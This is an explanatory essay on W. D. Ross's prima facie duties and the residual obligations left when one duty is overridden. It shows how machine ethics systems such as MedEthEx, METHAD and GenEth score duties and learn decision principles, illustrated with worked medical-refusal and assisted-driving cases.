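# Prima facie duties in machine ethics systems, and what an agent owes after overriding one

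## Ross's prima facie duties and what is left when one is overridden

A prima facie duty is a moral consideration for or against an action, such as having made a promise, that a stronger duty can outweigh in a given case. The term comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930), in which the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross argued that no single rule explains why right acts are right. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable, later adopted the idea. Several of their systems, above all those of the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, score each possible action on a handful of such duties and then determine which action is preferable.

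A system that chooses in this way will often violate one duty to satisfy another. Ross thought that an agent still owes something even when this is the right choice. For example, a person who rightly breaks a promise still has to make it up to whoever was counting on it. We need to understand what Ross meant before we can decide whether a machine should do the same and how it could work out what it owes.

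### Seven duties

Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. On Kant's view, as Ross presents it, duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth may not be broken even to relieve distress. On G. E. Moore's "ideal utilitarian" view, the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, and a promise matters only through the good that keeping it does. Ross thought neither view fits what people believe on reflection. They believe that one may break a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident, which Kant's view rules out, but not that every gain, however small, justifies breaking a promise. Suppose keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, and doing something else would give 1,001 units to B, to whom the agent has promised nothing, with all other effects equal. A utilitarian has to break the promise. Ross held that only a much larger difference would justify breaking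 it.

The usual reply is that the other effects are never equal, since keeping a promise strengthens general trust (add x) and breaking one weakens it (subtract y). Ross answered by raising B's benefit. If B stands to gain 1,000 + x + y + z, breaking the promise produces z more good than keeping it, and the utilitarian again has to break it, however small z is.

In place of the single duty Ross put a list, sorted by the kind of fact that gives rise to each duty.

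| Duty | What gives rise to it |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, explicit or implied, including the implied undertaking not to lie |
| Reparation | A previous wrongful act of one's own |
| Gratitude | Services that other people have done for one |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness, actual or possible, that does not match people's merit |
| Beneficence | The existence of others whose virtue, intelligence or pleasure one can improve |
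| Self-improvement | The chance to improve one's own virtue or intelligence |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that one's acts can harm others |

Ross did not claim that his list of prima facie duties was complete, and a few pages later he shortened it by treating justice and self-improvement as ways of producing good. This left the five basic duties that appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010). He ranked non-maleficence above beneficence because we do not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. He also gave great weight to keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services, but he saw no other general rules for ranking the duties.

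Ross used "prima facie duty" to mean an objective feature of an act, such as keeping a promise, that would make the act what the agent ought to do if it had no other morally significant feature. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a special kind of duty, though none of the seven is strictly a duty, and because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. What the agent ought to do once all the features count is the duty proper. Ross compared this with mechanics, where gravity gives a body a tendency to move in one direction but its actual path depends on every force acting on it. The right act is the one, among those open to the agent, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

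Ross gave no method for calculating which duty prevails. He took the general principles to be self-evident, like axioms, but the verdict in a particular case to be no more than probable opinion, reached much as one judges the beauty of a poem that has both merits and defects. His lecture *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises* (1939), part of his later book *Foundations of Ethics*, comes closest to a formula. It suggests that promising a benefit makes it n times as binding as the same benefit unpromised, where n is always greater than 1 and grows with the explicitness of the promise. If the promised benefit is worth V and the rival one W, the agent should keep the promise unless W is greater than n × V. If n is 3, a promised visit worth 10 units would give way only to something worth more than 30. Ross doubted that anyone could assign n a definite value.

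### The broken appointment

In Ross's example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and then has the chance to help the victims of a serious accident. Each act is prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another. Keeping the appointment fulfils a promise but leaves people in distress, while helping relieves distress but breaks the promise. Ross judged that relieving distress is here "more of a duty", so helping is the duty proper. Fidelity is the overridden duty, since helping violates it and keeping the appointment would have served it better.

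Ross wrote that when another duty overrides a promise, the agent still recognises the prima facie duty to keep it. This recognition leads the agent to feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction". The agent also recognises a duty "to make up somehow to the promisee" for the breach.

Ross says we must make it up to the promisee "somehow" but doesn't specify how, so an apology, an explanation or a second appointment might each be enough. He calls this "our duty" without the qualifier "prima facie", although on his own theory we would almost certainly have to weigh it against other duties. If we came across another accident on the way to apologise, for example, helping the victims would come first. He also gives no argument for the duty. He reports that we recognise it when we think ourselves justified in breaking a promise, and he treats such convictions, if they survive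 reflection, as the data of ethics.

### A reason, a feeling and an obligation

Philosophers call what is left of an overridden duty a moral remainder, or moral residue. They use these terms for at least three things, which are easy to confuse because Ross mentions them all in one sentence.

An overridden prima facie duty still counts as a reason. In his 1939 lecture, Ross distinguished overriding such a duty from abolishing it. Suppose an agent has promised to meet a friend. If the friend no longer wants to meet, the promise has no force left. If keeping the promise would leave the agent unfit for many other useful services, the agent may be absolved from keeping it, but the prima facie obligation remains. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the agent stops to help at an accident and an ambulance arrives early, the agent ought to set off for the appointment, unless the friend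 has called it off.

Compunction is a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes remorse and guilt, which include the belief that one has done wrong, from regret, which does not. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but will be right to think she did nothing wrong. Ross made roughly the same distinction, though later philosophers have disputed whether guilt can be fitting after a right choice.

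A residual obligation is an obligation to act, such as making it up to the promisee. We cannot infer it from the reason or the feeling, because each of the three can occur without the others. A donor who can afford to give to only one worthwhile charity also had a reason to give to the next one, but owes it nothing. A careful driver who kills a child through no fault of his own may feel something very like guilt, although he has overridden no duty. An obligation can also arise after the original duty has disappeared, as Ross noted of the duty that replaces the duty to return a borrowed book when the book is destroyed.

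For a machine, the obligation matters most, because we can ask whether a robot should send the friend a message without settling whether it can feel compunction.

### The gap in the duty of reparation

Ross does not explain why the agent owes the friend anything. Reparation, the obvious candidate on his list, does not apply as he words it. He introduces it as resting on "a previous wrongful act", and breaking the appointment was not wrongful because it was the agent's duty proper.

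Later work that uses Ross's list has the same problem. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) defines reparation as making amends for wrongs one has done. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models pick up a user's values or only surface preferences, uses all seven duties except gratitude and describes reparation as correcting past errors. But an agent that leaves a friend waiting in order to help accident victims has done no wrong and made no error. A machine using any of these definitions could be right to break a promise, and no duty of reparation would then require it to phone the friend.

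Ross also had a looser version of the duty of reparation. Six pages after first stating the duty, he derives it from "the infliction of injuries on others", without mentioning wrongfulness, and he seems to use "injure" and "harm" interchangeably. In 1939 he writes of "restitution for injury done", but his example is a rich miser who obtained £100 by pretending to be poor, which is plainly a wrong, so the phrase is weaker support for the looser version than it appears. Later in the 1930 chapter, too, he writes again of repairing "wrongs we have done". Even if harm is enough to create the duty, it covers a friend who stood in the rain for an hour but not one who was running late herself and lost nothing by the breach. Yet Ross says that the agent must make up for breaking the promise, whether or not harm came of it.

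The promise itself may provide a better ground. In the 1939 lecture Ross described fidelity as essentially a duty not to "let down" someone who has trusted us to do something. An agent who cannot come lets the friend down less badly by calling ahead and offering another day than by saying nothing and forgetting the matter. If the promise was overridden but not abolished, it is natural to think that it still governs whatever the agent can do for her. Ross did not draw this conclusion, though he came close in 1930. He argued then that if a carefully packed book is lost in the post, the sender must replace it, because he promised that the friend would have the book. By 1939 he held instead that a promise obliges us only to do our best to bring about what we promised, in which case the careful sender has already done his duty.

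Trust also doesn't explain every case. The army medic never promised the soldier a painless operation, so if she owes him anything afterwards, it is more likely because she harmed him than because she broke his trust.

A third possibility is that the duty to make it up to the friend rests on the moral values that doing so promotes. *Moral Dilemmas*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this explanation and treats Ross's case as one in which the agent did no wrong. It uses an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda will probably still talk to Belinda and offer her some tips. That is basic decency, even though no duties conflicted. The explanation is plausible, but it treats the friend as one possible beneficiary among many, and Ross's main complaint against Moore was that his theory treated everyone this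 way. When the agent has to make up for an overridden duty, the agent owes it to the person let down. Harm and disappointed trust therefore look like more promising grounds, each for a different range of overridden duties, and a designer who wanted a machine to respond to both would have to write them in.

### Why machine ethics took up Ross

The Andersons also turned to Ross because they wanted machines to be what the philosopher James Moor called explicit ethical agents, which represent ethical principles and calculate from them what to do. Moor distinguished these from implicit ethical agents, whose designers have constrained them to behave acceptably. A pill dispenser that physically cannot release a double dose would be implicit. A care robot that weighs a patient's health against her wish to be left alone, and can cite the principle it applied, would be explicit. The Andersons preferred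 explicit agents partly because they can justify their choices and partly because they have principles to apply in situations their designers did not foresee.

They began with a single-principle theory. Their program Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one likely to yield the most net pleasure. The user rates each affected person's pleasure on a five-step scale, which the program converts to numbers from 2 to −2, and its likelihood, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected and recommends the act with the highest total. A great pleasure that is not very likely counts for 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, slightly less than a mild pleasure with a likelihood of 0.5, which counts for 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The friend left waiting would add a small negative number to the total, which would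 not show who she was or what the agent had promised her.

Anderson and colleagues judge a theory by four tests. It should never make the same act both right and wrong (consistency), it should give an answer in every dilemma (completeness), people should be able to follow it (practicality), and its verdicts should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think act utilitarianism can meet the first three but fails the last, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Kant's theory protects rights better, but Anderson and Anderson note in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that it can be criticized for ignoring consequences. Ross's list can account for both rights and consequences. It is also easy to adapt, since medicine and journalism can each have their own set of duties and a designer can add a missing one. The approach now extends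 well beyond the Andersons' systems. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that the common aim of making language models helpful, honest and harmless already amounts to a set of prima facie duties, since the three can conflict.

Without a procedure for settling conflicts, however, the Andersons think that Ross's theory can fail all four tests. An act may be right under one duty and wrong under another, which leaves the agent with no single answer to follow, and anyone can rationalise a favoured option by declaring its duty the weightiest. The charge of inconsistency seems unfair. Ross answered a version of it from the critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge in 1939. He replied that his principles are only claims about what tends to make an act right, such as keeping a promise or producing good, and that two such claims never contradict each other. The charge of incompleteness is harder to answer. Ross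 replied to similar complaints that it is not the place of moral philosophy to supply a theory that is easy to apply, but this does not help a programmer.

The Andersons illustrate the difficulty with an example. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their gutters today, but a friend to whom you owe a favour calls because her car has broken down. Fidelity, beneficence and gratitude all bear on the choice, and Ross gives no rule for weighing them, only judgement, which people tend to exercise in their own favour. The Andersons ask only what you should do, although either choice will let someone down. They set out to have a machine learn the missing rule from cases on which ethicists already agree, and first tried this with a medical adviser called MedEthEx.

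## Scoring actions and learning a decision principle: MedEthEx

MedEthEx advises health care workers on one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a clinician recommended, and the clinician must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again intrudes on a patient who has thought the decision through, while accepting the refusal may leave a patient to suffer because of a false rumour or an irrational fear.

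Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe MedEthEx as a first step towards machines that can deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way. They began with an adviser because it was easier to build than a robot that acts on its own. The user can supply the facts of the case, and the program can leave the decision to the user when ethicists disagree. They also expected the public to more readily accept a machine that gives moral advice than one that acts on its own moral judgement.

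MedEthEx replaces Ross's seven duties with a shorter list from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The book takes beneficence, non-maleficence and justice from Ross and adds respect for autonomy, which reflects medicine's move away from doctors deciding for their patients. Justice is not relevant to this dilemma, so three duties remain. Anderson and colleagues also chose medicine because its ethicists agree more often than those in other applied fields, which gives the program more cases to learn from.

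### What the scores mean

Each action receives a score for each of the three duties. The scores run from −2 to +2, like Jeremy's pleasure ratings, and combine how strongly and for how long the action affects the patient. In this dilemma, they mean the following.

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve quality of life significantly | Accepts a refusal that the clinician believes is fully autonomous |
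| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve quality of life somewhat | Accepts a refusal that the clinician believes is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve quality of life | Not used |
| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved quality of life somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
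| −2 | Likely to cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved quality of life significantly | Not used |

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the illness and the likely results of going without treatment. The patient must also be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The autonomy column has no 0 because the dilemma always involves autonomy, and no −2 because the clinician never considers forcing treatment on anyone.

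For each duty, users answer a series of questions in the interface. Each answer leads either to another question or to a score, so users do not have to choose the numbers themselves.

In the table, accepting a patient's refusal counts as causing whatever harm the treatment would have prevented. This extends non-maleficence beyond Ross's duty, which concerned harm done by one's own acts. He might have counted some of these omissions as failures of beneficence. In MedEthEx, the two duties differ mainly in what the patient stands to lose, which is protection from harm for non-maleficence and improved quality of life for beneficence.

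The two actions have opposite scores on both of these duties. If trying again would prevent severe harm (+2), accepting the refusal would allow it (−2). A case therefore depends on only three facts: the harm at stake (absent, moderate or severe), the possible benefit (absent, moderate or significant), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

### The four training cases

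Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of the 18.

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The clinician should accept, since the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, having heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The refusal is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the clinician should accept it.
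- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. The clinician should try again.
- A patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large benign growth from his face. It has damaged his career and social life, but he has resigned himself to being an outcast, and the doctor believes that depression lies behind the refusal. The clinician should try again.

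In the table below, each set of three numbers lists the values for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The differentials are the right action's scores minus the wrong action's, so a negative differential means that the duty favours the wrong action.

| Refusal | Try Again | Accept | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, on religious grounds | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | Accept | (−4, −4, +3) |
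| Symptom relief, because of a rumour | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | Accept | (0, −2, +2) |
| Chemotherapy, in denial | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | Try Again | (+2, +2, −2) |
| Facial surgery, from depression | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | Try Again | (0, +4, −2) |

These are the positive examples. Anderson and colleagues made four negative examples by swapping the actions, which reverses every sign. If accepting is preferable to trying again in the religious case, then trying again is not preferable to accepting, so the principle must not cover (+4, +4, −3). The other negative examples are (0, +2, −2) for the rumour, (−2, −2, +2) for the chemotherapy and (0, −4, +2) for the surgery.

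### Learning the clauses

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all positive examples and none of the negative ones. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, think it suits ethics because it can generalise from few examples and produces rules that people can read and adjust. Anderson and colleagues chose it because they did not know in advance how the duties relate to one another, or even whether those relationships are transitive, and logical rules can express a wider range of relationships than numerical weights.

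The program learns when one action "supersedes" another, meaning it is ethically preferable. It starts from the most general rule, that every action supersedes every other, which covers all the positive examples but also all the negative ones. It then narrows the rule into clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differentials, and one action supersedes another if the differentials meet all three minimums in at least one clause.

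| Clause | Learned from | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Antibiotic | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | Symptom relief | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | Chemotherapy | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | Facial surgery | −4 | 3 | −2 |

A minimum of −4 has no effect, because no differential can be lower. We can trace every other minimum to the negative examples. In the religious case the autonomy differential is 3, while in the negative examples it is −3, −2, 2 and 2. A minimum of 3 on autonomy therefore excludes all four, so clause 1 does not need to constrain the other duties.

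The rumour case is harder to isolate because its autonomy differential is only 2, the same as in the negatives for chemotherapy and surgery. Clause 2 therefore has to exclude those negatives using other duties. Its minimum of −1 on non-maleficence excludes the chemotherapy negative, which has −2, and its minimum of −3 on beneficence excludes the surgery negative, which has −4. Its minimum of −1 on autonomy excludes the remaining two. In all four clauses, each minimum that has any effect is exactly one point above a negative example that it excludes. The program restricts its rule only as far as the evidence requires, so the rule covers every other case until a counterexample is found.

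As Anderson and colleagues state the principle, a health care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. Clauses 3 and 4 supply these two conditions, and clauses 1 and 2 cover the cases in which the worker should accept the refusal. The principle fits Ross's view that non-maleficence is the weightier duty, since a small harm justifies challenging the refusal but a small loss of benefit does not.

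### Deciding a new case by hand

Suppose a patient refuses a drug because of an irrational fear of its side effects. The drug would prevent some harm but would not otherwise improve her life. Trying again to persuade her scores (+1, 0, −1), and accepting her refusal scores (−1, 0, +1).

To test whether trying again supersedes accepting, we subtract the second set of scores from the first and get (2, 0, −2). Clause 3 requires at least 1 on non-maleficence and at least −2 on autonomy, and the case meets both minimums. One true clause is enough, so trying again is preferable.

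The reverse comparison gives (−2, 0, 2), which fails every clause: clause 1 on autonomy, clauses 2 and 3 on non-maleficence, and clause 4 on beneficence. MedEthEx therefore advises the clinician to try again, which overrides the duty to respect autonomy.

### How much the result shows

MedEthEx learned a principle from four training cases, and that principle gives the accepted verdict in all 18 possible cases of one type of dilemma. Those verdicts came from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's 1989 book *Deciding for Others* and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues say reflect a general consensus. They did not report asking a separate panel of ethicists.

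Getting the other 14 cases right is less impressive than it sounds, because 12 of them follow from the training cases by common sense. If a clinician should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, the clinician should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. Another follows from the training case about the rumour, and three more follow from the one about chemotherapy. Only two, including the case worked through above, required the program to go beyond its training cases. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent moderate or severe harm without otherwise improving the patient's life.

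Each of the 18 cases is also a combination of scores, and very different situations can produce the same combination. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, point out that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would receive the same scores as the religious refusal of an antibiotic, although many countries forbid active euthanasia. They also ask whether the religious patient is free of outside pressure, since a religious leader may have influenced the decision. A clinician who believed this had happened would score accepting the refusal as +1 for autonomy instead of +2, and MedEthEx would then advise trying again. Much of the moral judgement therefore goes into the scoring, before the learned principle is applied.

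Outside this dilemma, the principle can contradict itself. Suppose two treatments respect the patient's wishes equally, but A is one point better on non-maleficence and B is three points better on beneficence. Comparing A with B gives (1, −3, 0), which satisfies clause 3, so A supersedes B. Comparing B with A gives (−1, 3, 0), which satisfies clause 4, so B supersedes A. Inductive logic programming guarantees only that the rule excludes the negative examples it was given, and none of the four resembled this case. The conflict can't arise among the 18 cases, because non-maleficence and beneficence never favour different actions in them. Anderson and colleagues expected to refine the principle as new cases exposed such errors, and their later system GenEth learns principles for other domains.

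### Why fixed weights fail

A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each duty's differential by its weight and add the results. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that such weights cannot capture how the duties relate, but they cited a 2005 paper of theirs instead of printing a proof. The four training cases are enough to prove the claim.

Let a, b and c be the non-negative weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In the chemotherapy case, trying again must score higher than accepting, so 2a + 2b − 2c > 0, which means a + b > c. In the religious case, accepting must score higher, so 3c − 4a − 4b > 0, which means a + b < ¾c. No non-negative weights satisfy both conditions.

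Allowing negative weights doesn't help, because the rumour case requires b to be less than c and the surgery case requires b to be more than half of c, so c must be positive. Dyoub and colleagues are wrong to describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duty satisfaction, because its clauses contain no weights and no set of weights could reproduce its training cases.

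The proof depends on the scale, however. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than accepting a doubtful one, although the ethicists treat the difference as decisive. If it scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 3 for non-maleficence, 2 for beneficence and 2.5 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. In the religious case, for example, accepting would gain 9 × 2.5 = 22.5 from autonomy and lose 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 20 from the other two duties. The proof therefore rules out fixed weights for these particular scores, but not the numerical weighing of ethical duties in general.

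Pontier and Hoorn built a program that weights non-maleficence at 0.74, beneficence at 0.52 and autonomy at 1, on a scale that halves MedEthEx's scores. They tested it on six cases from Buchanan and Brock, including all four of MedEthEx's training cases. The weights alone gave the right answer in five. In the sixth, the religious refusal, trying again scored 0.76 and accepting scored −0.26, so the program would have tried again to persuade a patient whose mind was made up. They fixed this with an extra rule that adds 2 to any action with the maximum autonomy score, which works much like raising +2 to +8. They conceded that this supported Anderson and colleagues' point about weights, though they thought many laypeople would also question a refusal of life-saving medicine.

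Even with the extra rule, Pontier and Hoorn's weights give a different answer from MedEthEx in one of the 18 cases, the one worked by hand above, which they did not test. In that case, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74 = −0.13 and accepting scores +0.13, so their program would accept the refusal. Yet they endorse the principle that any violation of non-maleficence justifies challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous. To follow it, they would have to raise the weight of non-maleficence above 1, and so above the weight of autonomy, which they consider the most important duty.

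### METHAD

METHAD, which a team at the Technical University of Munich published in 2022, applies the same three duties to a much wider range of medical dilemmas. It advises on whether to carry out a treatment in cases such as abortion, consent by minors, advance directives and the withdrawal of life support. Its developers left out justice because what counts as a fair distribution of resources varies between health systems.

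METHAD's developers considered learning logical rules, as MedEthEx does, but decided against it because such rules give yes-or-no answers, and clinical ethics often needs more graded ones. Realistic cases also involve so many interacting factors that the list of rules would become long and convoluted. They rejected deep neural networks because these need far more cases than they could collect and are hard to interpret. They chose a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which every node stands for something people can name, such as the patient's capacity to decide or the duty of beneficence. METHAD's map has 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections.

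The user enters up to 20 facts about the case, including how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely that is, what the side effects might be and how well the patient can make decisions. If the patient lacks capacity, METHAD also takes account of any advance directive and of how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of the connections and adds up the results. An S-shaped function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which the node passes on. This repeats until the values settle, and the output node gives a recommendation from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

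*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (2023) explains how a genetic algorithm sets the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights and refines them over many generations. In each generation, it keeps the sets whose recommendations come closest to the known answers and combines them to produce new ones, with occasional random changes.

The developers took 69 cases from published collections. Many came with a preferred solution. For the rest, the team's ethicists judged what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The developers also added copies of the cases with a single fact changed, so the algorithm could learn which facts matter.

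METHAD was trained on two thirds of the cases and tested on the remaining third, using three different splits and ten models for each. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as approval, METHAD agreed with the expected answer in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Its output differed from the expected value by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. Results on the test cases varied widely by category.

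| Category | Cases | Agreement on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Each category has so few cases that the differences are only suggestive, and the mental health figure means very little. The overall 75% also partly measures agreement with the team's own ethicists.

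METHAD did especially badly on the kind of case that fixed weights can't handle. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as when Jehovah's Witnesses decline blood transfusions, its recommendations to treat them against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. The proof that fixed weights fail doesn't apply directly to METHAD, because its S-shaped function makes the map non-linear. The developers attributed the error to the training data, in which large benefits and few side effects usually went with a recommendation to treat. They added more variations in which autonomy is decisive, which reduced the error.

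METHAD's 75% and MedEthEx's perfect record measure different things. MedEthEx handles one dilemma, and its user judges beforehand how serious the harm is and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. METHAD has to work out more of this from the facts of the case, and its developers tested it on unseen cases, most of which do not follow from the training cases by common sense. The developers do not intend it to be used unsupervised, and suggest that it could help train medical students or give patients and relatives informal guidance.

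## Building a principle for a new domain and testing it: GenEth

MedEthEx's designers chose its three duties and the range of scores before giving it any cases. They could do this because medical ethics already had a standard list of duties. Driving and search and rescue have no such list, so *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a system of the same name that starts with no duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and enters example cases. The system works out from these cases which duties matter and how finely to score them, then learns a principle by inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx does.

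### How duties enter the system

For each case, the ethicist says which action is right and which ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, the actions have. A whole number shows how far a feature is present in an action (positive) or absent from it (negative). GenEth then infers a duty to maximise each feature that is present in the right action and to minimise each feature that is absent from it. For a duty to maximise, the duty score equals the feature's score. For a duty to minimise, the sign flips, so an action that involves harm at +1 scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm.

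In *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the system, Anderson and Anderson consider, as an example, whether a medication reminder system should notify an overseer when a patient refuses to take the medication.

In the first case the patient will come to harm without the medication, so notifying is right. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, scored from −1 to +1.

In the second case, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the system should not notify. Benefit is absent from the right action, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and GenEth switches to a duty to maximise benefit. But now the right action does worse than notifying on the only duty in the case. GenEth requires the right action to do better on at least one duty, so it prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist supplies respect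 for the patient's autonomy, then adds it to the first case as well.

In the third case, the benefit is bigger because the medication would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and notifying is right. But notifying scores +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, the same as in the second case, where the verdict was the opposite. GenEth treats this as a contradiction, because two cases with identical scores can't have different right answers. The ethicist has to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a range, and chooses to score benefit from −2 to +2.

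GenEth derives a principle from these three cases that is equivalent to the one from the Andersons' earlier medical work, except that autonomy has a narrower range. The Andersons count this as a validation of GenEth. The result shows that the system can arrive at the earlier principle without having the duties built in. But the cases came from the earlier research, and an ethicist who had never seen that research might have named other features.

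In a fourth case, the benefit is again small, but the patient doesn't respond at all. The ethicist thinks the overseer should know, which contradicts the second case. No change in the size of the benefit would explain the difference, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction. In the final principle, an advantage of 1 on interaction is enough to make notifying preferable.

GenEth therefore relies on an ethicist to name every feature. The ethicist may do this in response to a contradiction, when first entering a case, or without entering a case at all. A duty to make amends for a missed appointment would appear only if an ethicist thought to add a feature for it, and none of the worked examples includes one. The examples also treat each choice as complete in itself, though the earlier paper mentions, as future work, that an agent might postpone one option and carry it out later, which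 Ross's agent could do with the appointment.

### The driving cases

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the learning algorithm with assisted driving. A driver is speeding, straying out of lane or about to hit something, and the car's automated control must either take over or leave the driver in control. The ethicist identifies five features and a duty to maximise each. The scores in the table are, in order, for preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

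| Case | Take control | Leave to driver | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swerve: the driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Drifting: the driver weaves in and out of the lane for no visible reason | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Hospital: the driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
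| 4. Hay bale: the driver brakes for a bale, with a vehicle close behind that will hit the car | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. Speeding: the driver goes far over the limit for no visible reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Pedestrian: the driver is about to hit someone and has not braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

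The scores are rough. Letting the driver hit a pedestrian gets −1 for imminent harm, while letting the driver be hit from behind gets −2.

As in MedEthEx, each case also produces a negative example with every sign reversed, which the principle must not cover. GenEth takes the cases one at a time and relearns the principle after each.

**Swerve.** Only the collision, lane and autonomy duties have come up so far. Each is scored from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with a minimum of −2 on all three duties, which covers every case, including the negative example (0, 0, −2). It then raises the minimums until they exclude that example, and a minimum of −1 on autonomy is enough to do so.

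**Drifting.** The negative example is now (0, −2, 2), and the existing clause covers it because its autonomy differential is 2. GenEth excludes it by adding a minimum of −1 on lane to that clause. The clause still doesn't cover the drifting case, where autonomy is −2, so GenEth adds another clause with a minimum of 1 on lane. A minimum of 0 would also have covered the negative example from the swerve.

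In the hospital case, the ethicist adds the speed limit and imminent harm. The principle doesn't change, because its clause on lane and autonomy already covers the case and neither clause covers the case's negative.

In the hay bale case, the ethicist widens the range of scores for collisions and imminent harm to run from −2 to 2. The negative example, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), satisfies the clause with minimums on lane and autonomy, so GenEth adds a minimum of −3 on imminent harm to that clause. No clause covers the hay bale case itself, so GenEth adds a third clause with a minimum of 1 on collisions.

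After four cases, one action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 better on staying in lane, or at least 1 better on preventing collisions, or at most 1 worse on staying in lane, 1 worse on respecting driver autonomy and 3 worse on preventing imminent harm. The speeding and pedestrian cases expand this principle to five clauses.

| Clause | Minimum differentials | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
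| 1 | Lane 1 | Drifting |
| 2 | Collisions 1 | Hay bale |
| 3 | Imminent harm 1 | Hospital, hay bale, pedestrian |
| 4 | Speed limit 1, imminent harm −1 | Speeding |
| 5 | Lane −1, autonomy −1, speed limit −1, imminent harm −1 | Swerve |

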